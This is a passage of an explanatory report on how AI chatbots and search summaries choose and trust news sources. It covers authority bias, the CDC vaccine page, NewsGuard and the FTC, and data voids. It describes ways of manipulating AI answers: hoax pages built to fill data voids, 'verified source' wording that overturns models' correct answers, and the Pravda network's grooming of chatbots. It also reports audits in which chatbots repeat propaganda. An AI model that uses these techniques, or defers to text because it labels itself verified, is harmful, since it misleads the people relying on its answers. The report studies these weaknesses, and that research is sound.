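Web search raised GPT-4o's score on the same claims by 0.50. This seems to be largely because the model could find PolitiFact's own article, which it linked to in 46 per cent of its answers. Gemini models, however, did worse with search than without it and hardly ever gave a link. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the gap between companies may have closed since.

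### Finding the right page

More recent systems search much better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news. The questions came from BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots answered 88.1 per cent correctly on average, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 per cent correctly. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

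Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 per cent, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7 per cent it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 3.3 per cent came from misreading the correct source. All three models agreed on just over half the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but labelling mistakes can't explain why so many more errors came from failing to find the right source than from misreading it.

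Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues attribute much of this gap to chatbots using English-language pages instead of local reporting. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots based their answers on English-language sources, which gave 10 to 12 per cent. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions.

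That ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, because English Wikipedia's share was only 3.1 per cent and Indian outlets split many of the other citations. English sources were even more prominent for Russian questions, where English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together supplied 5.4 per cent of citations, against 2.2 per cent for the leading Russian outlet, yet accuracy in Russian was close to that in English. Poor indexing of Hindi pages may matter more than competition from English ones. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results. In addition, BBC Hindi carried more of the local stories that chatbots find difficult in any language.

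In the sailors example, the test counts the BBC's figure as correct, so it marks a chatbot wrong for siding with several sources that give a different figure, even if they are right. Some of the 32.7 per cent are presumably disagreements between publishers, which the test settles by trusting one of them.

Search can also fail when the question contains a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some of the English questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. The tempting answer, "six friends and three mountain guides", describes nine people, not six. On the altered questions, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent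 of the time.

Noticing a false premise did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78 per cent of the false premises but chose the right option only 46 per cent of the time. Grok 4 spotted 59 per cent but chose the right option 70 per cent of the time, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. An approved list would offer no obvious protection here, since the wording of the wrong answer comes from the BBC's own article.

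### Credible sources and unsupported claims

Most people who encounter AI-written search answers see them in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found Overviews on 13.7 per cent of 55,393 trending searches from the United States, run in March and April 2026, and on 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions.

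The researchers compared the sites that overviews cited with those on the first page of results, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. The overviews' sources averaged 0.732 and the first page's averaged 0.611. Half of the first-page links led to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 14 per cent of the overviews' citations, which probably explains much of the difference. The overviews' sources were slightly less credible than the top three links on each page (0.736 compared with 0.753), so a person who usually clicks the first result would not get more credible information by reading the overview instead.

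Nearly 30 per cent of the sites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page, and these were a little more credible than the rest. A ranking boost for credible sites could produce this pattern, but so could a penalty for social media, and Google does not publish its method. The credibility scores cover only 60 per cent of the overviews' citations and 49 per cent of the first-page links. The overviews' advantage disappeared with one alternative set of ratings.

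Overviews that cited credible pages did not always report them faithfully. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the pages conflicted with one another on 1.4 per cent. The researchers did not read cited social media and video pages, and if those supported every claim they possibly could, the total would fall to about 5.3 per cent. An unsupported claim may still be true. The credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with how faithfully it reported them, so a better list of publishers alone would not fix this problem.

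### What a licensing deal provides

Contracts also affect which publishers a system can use. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and content owners by April 2026. One of the largest, reportedly worth more than $250 million, gives OpenAI access to new and past articles from News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*.

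A deal often includes a direct feed of articles, so the AI company doesn't need a crawler. According to Digiday, some publishers with Meta deals still block Meta's crawler and send articles directly from their servers to Meta's. Meta gets the text faster, and the publisher avoids repeated crawler visits. The AI system still has to find a supplied article, use it and cite it correctly.

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, although an ordinary Google search found every article within its first three results. A publisher's deal with an AI company did not guarantee that the company's tool would identify its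 articles accurately. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and supplied no link for that one. *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the most accurately identified publishers.

Search tools have improved a great deal since then, and later studies have mostly measured how often partners are cited rather than whether the citations are right. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), a vendor's analysis of 129.3 million citations, found that ChatGPT cited news pages from OpenAI's partners 48 per cent more often than pages from other publishers. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* warns against crediting the deals for partners' frequent citations. Seven of the ten most cited news sites in its data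 belong to OpenAI partners, but OpenAI may have signed publishers that are widely cited anyway.

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, studied Canada, where no news publisher had such a deal. They asked four companies' models about 140 Canadian news articles with web search switched on. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52 per cent of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked directly for sources, the models named them in 74 to 97 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Instructions about how to write an answer evidently work much better than the Icelandic instruction about where to search.

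Refusing access has a more visible effect than granting it. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, an OpenAI partner, in 58 per cent of its answers and the BBC, which has sought to block AI companies, in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5 per cent. OpenAI's deal with the *Guardian* can't fully explain the newspaper's prominence, because Google's Gemini used it in 53 per cent of answers. The BBC's absence from ChatGPT is easier to explain, because OpenAI told City AM, in *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects the choice of publishers that do not want ChatGPT to use their content.

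## When a trusted publisher is wrong or changes its position

An approved list or a licensing deal determines which publishers a system reads, but those publishers can still fail it in four ways.

A publisher can make an honest mistake. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues linking autism to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. According to History of Vaccines, the study examined only 12 children and had no unvaccinated comparison group, and Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved an association. Nothing suggests that the journal's editors acted in bad faith. The journal later retracted the paper, so a system that checks for retractions would eventually have dropped the claim.

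A publisher can also be captured, meaning that someone with priorities other than accuracy, such as a government or a commercial sponsor, gains control of it. Capture is harder to recover from than an honest mistake because the people who would normally correct errors lose the power to do so, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. Someone can also impersonate a publisher that has done nothing wrong, for instance by buying a domain it let expire and passing off text as the publisher's. Finally, a list of trusted publishers can exclude someone who has the right answer before any publisher on it does.

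### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies had shown no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes the replacement text, in which the CDC calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

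CNN's Koda reports that the CDC made the change at the direction of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the agency's chief medical officer that August, told CIDRAP News that CDC scientists had no part in it. The health department's communications director defended the new text, telling CBS News that studies had not definitively ruled out an association and that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research on possible biological mechanisms.

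The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page. KFF Health News reports that the CDC added an asterisk and a notice that it had kept the phrase. Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote had helped Kennedy into office, said that Kennedy had promised to leave such statements on the site. The page's text therefore contradicted its heading. The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but still described the heading's claim as not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026). *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that a month later, Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link.

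The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is extensive. CIDRAP News counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, by independent researchers in seven countries, with 5.6 million participants. KEYT (2025) describes one of the largest, in which researchers followed more than 650,000 Danish children from the age of one. About 6,500 of them, or 1 per cent, were diagnosed with autism, and the risk did not differ significantly between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not. The CDC left this study out of its new account of the MMR evidence. Autism Speaks' *Do vaccines cause autism?* describes another Danish study, of over 467,000 children, which found no difference between vaccines with and without thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and no effect of a higher dose.

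The CDC's new wording is hard to refute because no study can completely rule out an effect. A study can show that any effect must be smaller than some limit, and a larger study can lower that limit, but never to zero. "Studies have not ruled it out" would therefore be true even if vaccines had no effect on autism. The wording has a narrower point in its favour, since both Danish studies focus on one vaccine or one ingredient, while "infant vaccines" is a wider category. But a gap in the research is not evidence of harm, and the MMR result held whether or not the children had received other vaccines, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis.

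### What a system that relies on the CDC would answer

Suppose a clinic's chatbot is allowed to search only the CDC's site. On 18 November 2025, a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot answers that studies have found no link. Two days later, another parent asks the same question, and the chatbot answers that studies have not ruled it out, citing the same address as before. Nobody at the clinic has changed anything, and a filter that checks addresses would not detect the change. If the system divides pages into passages before searching them, it might instead retrieve only the page's heading and answer that vaccines do not cause autism, again citing the same address.

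A system that searched a copy of the site saved in October would have kept giving the better answer, but only because the copy was out of date. A model answering from memory could also give the better answer, since most of the pages it learned from predate the change. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes an earlier GPT-4 answer that there was no credible scientific evidence for a link.

It is unknown how much current chatbots resist the new text, because no published test appears to have measured their answers about vaccines and autism after 19 November 2025. The audit of five chatbots in CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* included questions about vaccines, but the researchers ran it in February 2025. Other tests measure whether chatbots will write vaccine disinformation on request, not how they answer a worried parent.

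A system that compared sources would have found the conflict at once. The World Health Organization reviewed research published through 2025 and concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called the evidence clear and unambiguous. Medical, public health and autism organisations rejected the CDC's text in a joint statement, AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). Officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii also rejected it, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change With False Information* (2025). It is unclear whether other federal health pages kept the old wording.

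However, these bodies have read much the same studies, so their conclusions are not independent, and a joint statement is a single text no matter how many organisations sign it. The studies are closer to independent, because different teams examined different children in different countries.

Even so, a system that weighs sources by reputation could side with the CDC. If its builder rates the agency as right 95 per cent of the time, and cautiously treats all the medical societies and foreign agencies together as one source that is right 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratios are 19 for the CDC's new position and 9 against it. Starting from even odds, that makes the new position 68 per cent probable.

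The mistake is using the 95 per cent figure, which the agency earned when its scientists wrote the pages. A track record changes slowly after new people take control. If 95 of an agency's last 100 claims were right and its next ten are all wrong, its record falls only to 86 per cent. A better question is how likely the CDC would have been to publish this text if it were misleading. Kennedy held his view before he took office, and he ordered the change without the agency's scientists, so the page would probably read the same whatever the studies had found. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the conclusion has to rest on the other sources.

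The same reasoning doesn't justify dropping the CDC altogether. On the day of the change, Houry told health journalists that she would not trust the agency's information on autism, which is a judgement about one subject. A builder who removed the whole site would also lose pages that political appointees have had no reason to alter, though outsiders may find it hard to tell which pages those are.

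### How models respond to a "verified source"

Comparing sources helps only if the model will disagree with a source that sounds official. Kumar and Chopra tested this in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), using trivia questions and eight models. Some prompts included a note that gave a wrong answer "according to the verified source". In others, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

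In seven of the eight models, the note from the verified source overturned 45 to 88 per cent of the answers the model had got right without it. The table shows the five models for which Kumar and Chopra give exact figures for both kinds of prompt. The last two columns cover a common set of 1,024 questions but the first does not, so its figures are not exactly comparable with the others.

| Model | Correct answers overturned by "verified source" | Rise in wrong answers: "verified source" | Rise in wrong answers: user |
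|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The user hardly ever swayed GPT-5.4 or Grok-4.20, but the source often did. The difference was smaller for other models. The user had 85 per cent as much effect as the source on Qwen3.5, 75 per cent as much on OLMo-3.1, and about as much on OLMo-2. Neither swayed Gemini, so not every model has this weakness.

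Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "pretty sure" is much weaker than "verified". In all five open models, whose weights anyone can download, a hedged suggestion from a source overturned fewer answers than a verified one. But when Kumar and Chopra later tested three of these models with an identically worded claim, attributed either to a verified expert source or to the user, a gap of 20 to 50 percentage points remained.

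They then looked for the cause inside the open models. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted the average for the same questions with no endorsement. The difference is a direction $\hat{v}$ that goes with being told something by a source. They computed a second direction for being told something by a user. To test what a direction does, they removed it from the model's activations $h$ while the model was answering:

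$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 78 points and slightly raised agreement with the user. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction cut agreement with the user by 37 points, a little more than removing the user direction did.

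The two directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.90. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation rather than a finding, that most of each direction represents the fact that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder represents who. Developers have worked on making models less deferential to users, but in practice a model that passes tests for deference to users can still defer to a misleading page.

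Suppressing the deference is possible in some models, but it could also make them ignore sources that are right. A related intervention cut Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong source from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent, but it cut OLMo-3.1's only from 83.4 to 64.0 per cent and barely affected Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source, which they would need to do to be useful for retrieval.

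The experiment is as relevant to impersonation as it is to capture. The note named no publisher and gave no sign that a source existed, yet most of the models abandoned correct answers. An impersonator may therefore not need to clone a trusted publisher's website, if a sentence claiming verification on an ordinary page has the same effect. This is a guess, because Kumar and Chopra put the claims directly in the prompt and did not run a live search. Builders probably also take a risk when they label everything from their approved list "verified", because the label would make a model most compliant when a listed publisher is wrong.

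### People the list leaves out

Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, said that she and others had been warning Congress about this kind of change. But she had resigned and no longer spoke for the CDC. A system limited to an approved list that included the CDC's website would therefore have read the new page but missed the person best placed to explain how it came about.

The earlier examples of exclusion are less dramatic. EarthSky had a newer count of Saturn's moons than NASA did, and the Icelandic list of trusted sites omitted the country's public broadcaster.

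Excluding sources that contradict trusted publishers usually prevents more errors than it causes, because most people who contradict the experts are wrong. If 100 outsiders each dispute something a trusted publisher has stated, and three of them are right, a list that excludes them all avoids 97 false claims and misses three true ones. The list's builder will never find out which three, because the system does not read them. The missed claims also concern questions where a trusted publisher is wrong, which is where an outside view is most useful.

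Adding people to a trusted list because they defy the institutions would be worse. Anti-vaccine groups still promote Wakefield's retracted paper, and Kennedy had founded an anti-vaccine organisation before he gained authority over the CDC. That authority put him on every list that included the agency, without any new evidence. It would help to admit claims based on their data, such as a measurement that others can repeat, regardless of who makes them. But someone would then have to assess the data, which is the work the list was supposed to save.

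### Who draws up the list

A builder can hand this work to a company that rates publishers. The best known is probably NewsGuard, which two journalists founded in 2018. Its staff score each news site from 0 to 100 on nine weighted criteria, such as whether the site repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. They invite the site to comment before they publish the score and their reasons for it. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company has rated 38,742 sources, and more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with it.

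The main argument for such ratings is that there are too many websites to check individually. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers, among others, and an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites. Developers of search systems have the same problem. Published criteria also help a site dispute its rating, whereas it can hardly contest a list that a developer keeps private.

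A score for a whole site can't show which pages are unreliable, though. The CDC changed one page on a very large website, so even a rater who noticed might not lower the overall score much.

Critics accuse NewsGuard of bias, mostly against conservatives. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low rating, campaigned against the company for years. In 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, claimed that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replies that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. It adds that Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued it over low ratings, and that a court dismissed the case because the ratings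 were protected opinion.

Neither side's argument shows whether the ratings are biased. A company can choose pairs of outlets that make it look fair, and complaints from left and right don't rule out a bias in either direction. But lower scores for conservative sites would not prove bias either, because those sites might be less accurate. A fair test would have raters judge articles without knowing who published them, or compare the ratings with how often each outlet's claims turned out to be true.

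The censorship charge is about what happens when many companies use the same ratings. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018 while investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers. NewsGuard called this retaliation for its journalism and sued in February 2026. Ferguson answered in March, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, that the FTC had sent similar demands to many other organisations and was investigating collusion, not opinions about the news.

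Part of Ferguson's argument deserves serious attention, whatever his motives. When most of an industry relies on one list, a publisher with an undeserved low score loses its income everywhere at once, much as an error in a shared source reaches the users of every AI system that relies on it. This is a reason to have several competing raters, but it doesn't show that a rater's judgements are wrong or that a government should restrict their use.

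The FTC's remedy went well beyond breaking up an agreement. In June 2025 the FTC approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that it reworded that September after comments from Newsmax and others. The merged company may not make agreements that steer advertising according to "political or ideological viewpoints", which the FTC defined to include views on the "veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". Under that definition, a finding that a site publishes false stories counts as a political or ideological viewpoint. The FTC later settled with three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms it described as materially identical. Those companies can still act on such judgements if an advertiser explicitly asks, so the restriction applies to the agencies' default lists and not to each advertiser's own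 choice.

The courts have not resolved the dispute. In a parallel case, a district court blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a group that had reported on advertising next to hateful posts on X, according to a D.C. Circuit order (2025). The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records in April 2026, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. A judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered.

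None of these orders applies to AI developers, who can still buy ratings or write their own lists. But if a developer hires an outside rater to guard against captured publishers, the government may be able to put pressure on the rater too. The FTC denies any political motive, but NewsGuard says the investigation cost it more than 28 per cent of what it earned from its services to advertisers. Smaller raters might give in to such pressure sooner.

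## Questions that few reliable pages answer

Ratings can help a system choose between publishers that have covered a question, but sometimes no rated publisher has. A search for an obscure product or a village near a front line may return only a few pages, all written by people who want to spread a particular answer. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft named this situation a data void in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) points out that far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and there is also far more material about basketball. The few people who write about the rarer subject therefore dominate its search results.

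Manipulators can also create a void by inventing a term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that some of them surrounded a new term with many pages, rather than promoting a single website, so that anyone curious about it would keep finding more.

Centralised trust and distributed verification both fail when few reliable pages answer a question. Trusted publishers haven't covered it, and the few pages that do often share one origin, so comparing them doesn't provide independent confirmation. A seller's praise is hardly evidence either, since someone selling a useless product would write much the same.

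The silence of trusted publishers can be evidence that something didn't happen, but only if they would normally have covered it. Suppose a group that monitors a war reports 90 per cent of village captures and never reports one that didn't happen. If there was an even chance that a village had been captured, and the group hasn't reported it, the chance drops to 9 per cent. But if a newspaper would cover only 5 per cent of real minor contests, its silence lowers an even chance that one took place only to 49 per cent.

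Many reputable news sites bar AI crawlers, so some voids exist for AI systems but not for people who can read those sites. But chatbots can also find pages that most people would miss. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield describes conspiracy theories debunked only on a Turkish-language page, which a chatbot found and summarised in English.

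### Three inventions

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had filled a void himself in 20 minutes. He wrote a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed less likely to treat it as a joke.

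No approved publisher had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating, and no other page contradicted the first. The added statement resembles the "verified source" notes that Kumar and Chopra tested, because in both cases models were apparently more likely to accept a text because of how it described itself. The BBC's article then filled this gap, since a search for the contest could now find an account of the hoax.

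The second invention was an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up and in 2024 placed two fake papers about it on a preprint server, a site that hosts papers before peer review. The papers contained obvious warnings, including a sentence saying that the whole paper was made up. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that chatbots had soon begun describing the condition as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised seeing an eye doctor, Perplexity stated how common it was, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

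By March 2026 the answers were more sceptical but inconsistent. ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up, then a few days later described it as a proposed form of a real condition. Other researchers had also cited one of the fake papers in a journal article, which the journal retracted after *Nature* asked about it. Until the retraction, a system that preferred peer-reviewed sources would have found one in that article, and a system that counted sources would have added it to the total, although all the sources had the same origin.

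Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a third case, which China Central Television broadcast. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. Wristbands are a common subject, but nobody else had written about this one, so no review contradicted the articles. Much of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of shaping web content so that AI systems will cite it, is ordinary marketing, but it also includes this technique.

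### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes pro-Kremlin material on a far larger scale. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for the news-rating company NewsGuard, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published that many articles in 2024 alone, or nearly 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than people, a practice known as grooming.

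In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: innocently, in a leading way, and as a malicious user might. The Decoder reports that 33.5 per cent of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48.2 per cent identified it as disinformation and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive.

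Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda stories containing the false claims. About 151 repeated a claim, so at least 95 did so without such a link. In those cases, the chatbots may have read Pravda pages without citing them, learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere, or accepted the question's premise. The 33 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the network caused the errors.

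*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested the grooming explanation a month later by putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern gave 416 answers in total. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Three concerned widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

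Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. None of the 34 came from the questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of question, whereas a void would produce them only where better sources were missing.

The results fit the second explanation better, but they are weaker evidence than 416 answers might suggest, because each question accounts for 32 of them. The finding that no chatbot cited Pravda on well-covered subjects rests on only three questions. The choice of chatbot also mattered as much as the subject. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers and Grok in six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did, even on the same obscure questions. The search tool behind each chatbot may explain this difference, but the study did not test that.

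Voids also explain the chatbots' citations of Pravda better than their false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, without citing Pravda once. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots invented the rest, because several chatbots made the same errors on the same questions, but can't rule it out.

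The grooming and void explanations are also largely compatible. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates and reposts pro-Kremlin stories indiscriminately. But a network that posts 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids without aiming at them. *AI and Data Voids* (2025), by NewsGuard's Sadeghi, similarly describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The disagreement is now mostly about intent and how often users come across the results.

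### What later audits measured

Researchers have since published several more audits, with failure rates from under 10 to about 70 per cent.

Carl Miller and two colleagues studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice for Demos, a British think tank. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have imposed sanctions on it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the team took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked AI chatbots about them in English, French and German. In one answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat. Overall, 16.6 per cent of answers served the foundation's aims, 52 per cent rejected or debunked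 the claims, and 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model, which had been available only to developers.

The Demos team also argues that the foundation deliberately designed its material for AI systems. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts 437 links to the foundation's material in the answers, spread over a group of sites that made one source look like many. Miller adds that 98 per cent of the pages the team audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post, objects that a common WordPress plugin adds this permission automatically and that it also appears on Demos' own site. This is a good objection, because a setting that also appears on innocent sites is poor evidence of deliberate design. The post also says that Demos cannot tell whether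 models found the claims in a search or learned them in training. That uncertainty matters less for the answers that linked to the foundation's material, although a model can produce a claim from its training and find a link afterwards.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked one neutral question about each claim and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. NPR counted every other answer as a failure, including those that repeated a claim but added a useful warning. Google objected that many of these answers gave helpful context and links, and that such questions are rare.

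NPR also checked how often ordinary search would have misled people. For this comparison, it counted only complete failures, meaning an answer that did not challenge the claim at all or a first page of results where every relevant link repeated it. Chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims they covered, but Google's usually succeeded.

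Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so only after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots supplied the news even after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. The test shows how easily users can get round the EU's ban, but not whether chatbots treat what RT publishes as true.

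The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which deliberately chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated these claims in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the largest of the 2026 audits, reports the lowest rate of agreement with Kremlin narratives. It describes a system that automatically generates questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. Answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10 per cent of the time on the propaganda questions, and even less often on the ordinary ones.

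| Audit | Choice of questions | Answers and systems | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda, in three wordings | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 questions, 10 of them very specific | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 from 5 models | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
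| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 15 recent false claims, in two wordings | 180 from 6 chatbots | Anything less than a full debunking | About 25% |
| RSF, September 2026 | Requests for sanctioned outlets' news | 6 chatbots | Supplying the news | 5 of the 6 chatbots |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
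| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions generated from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### How much the questions explain

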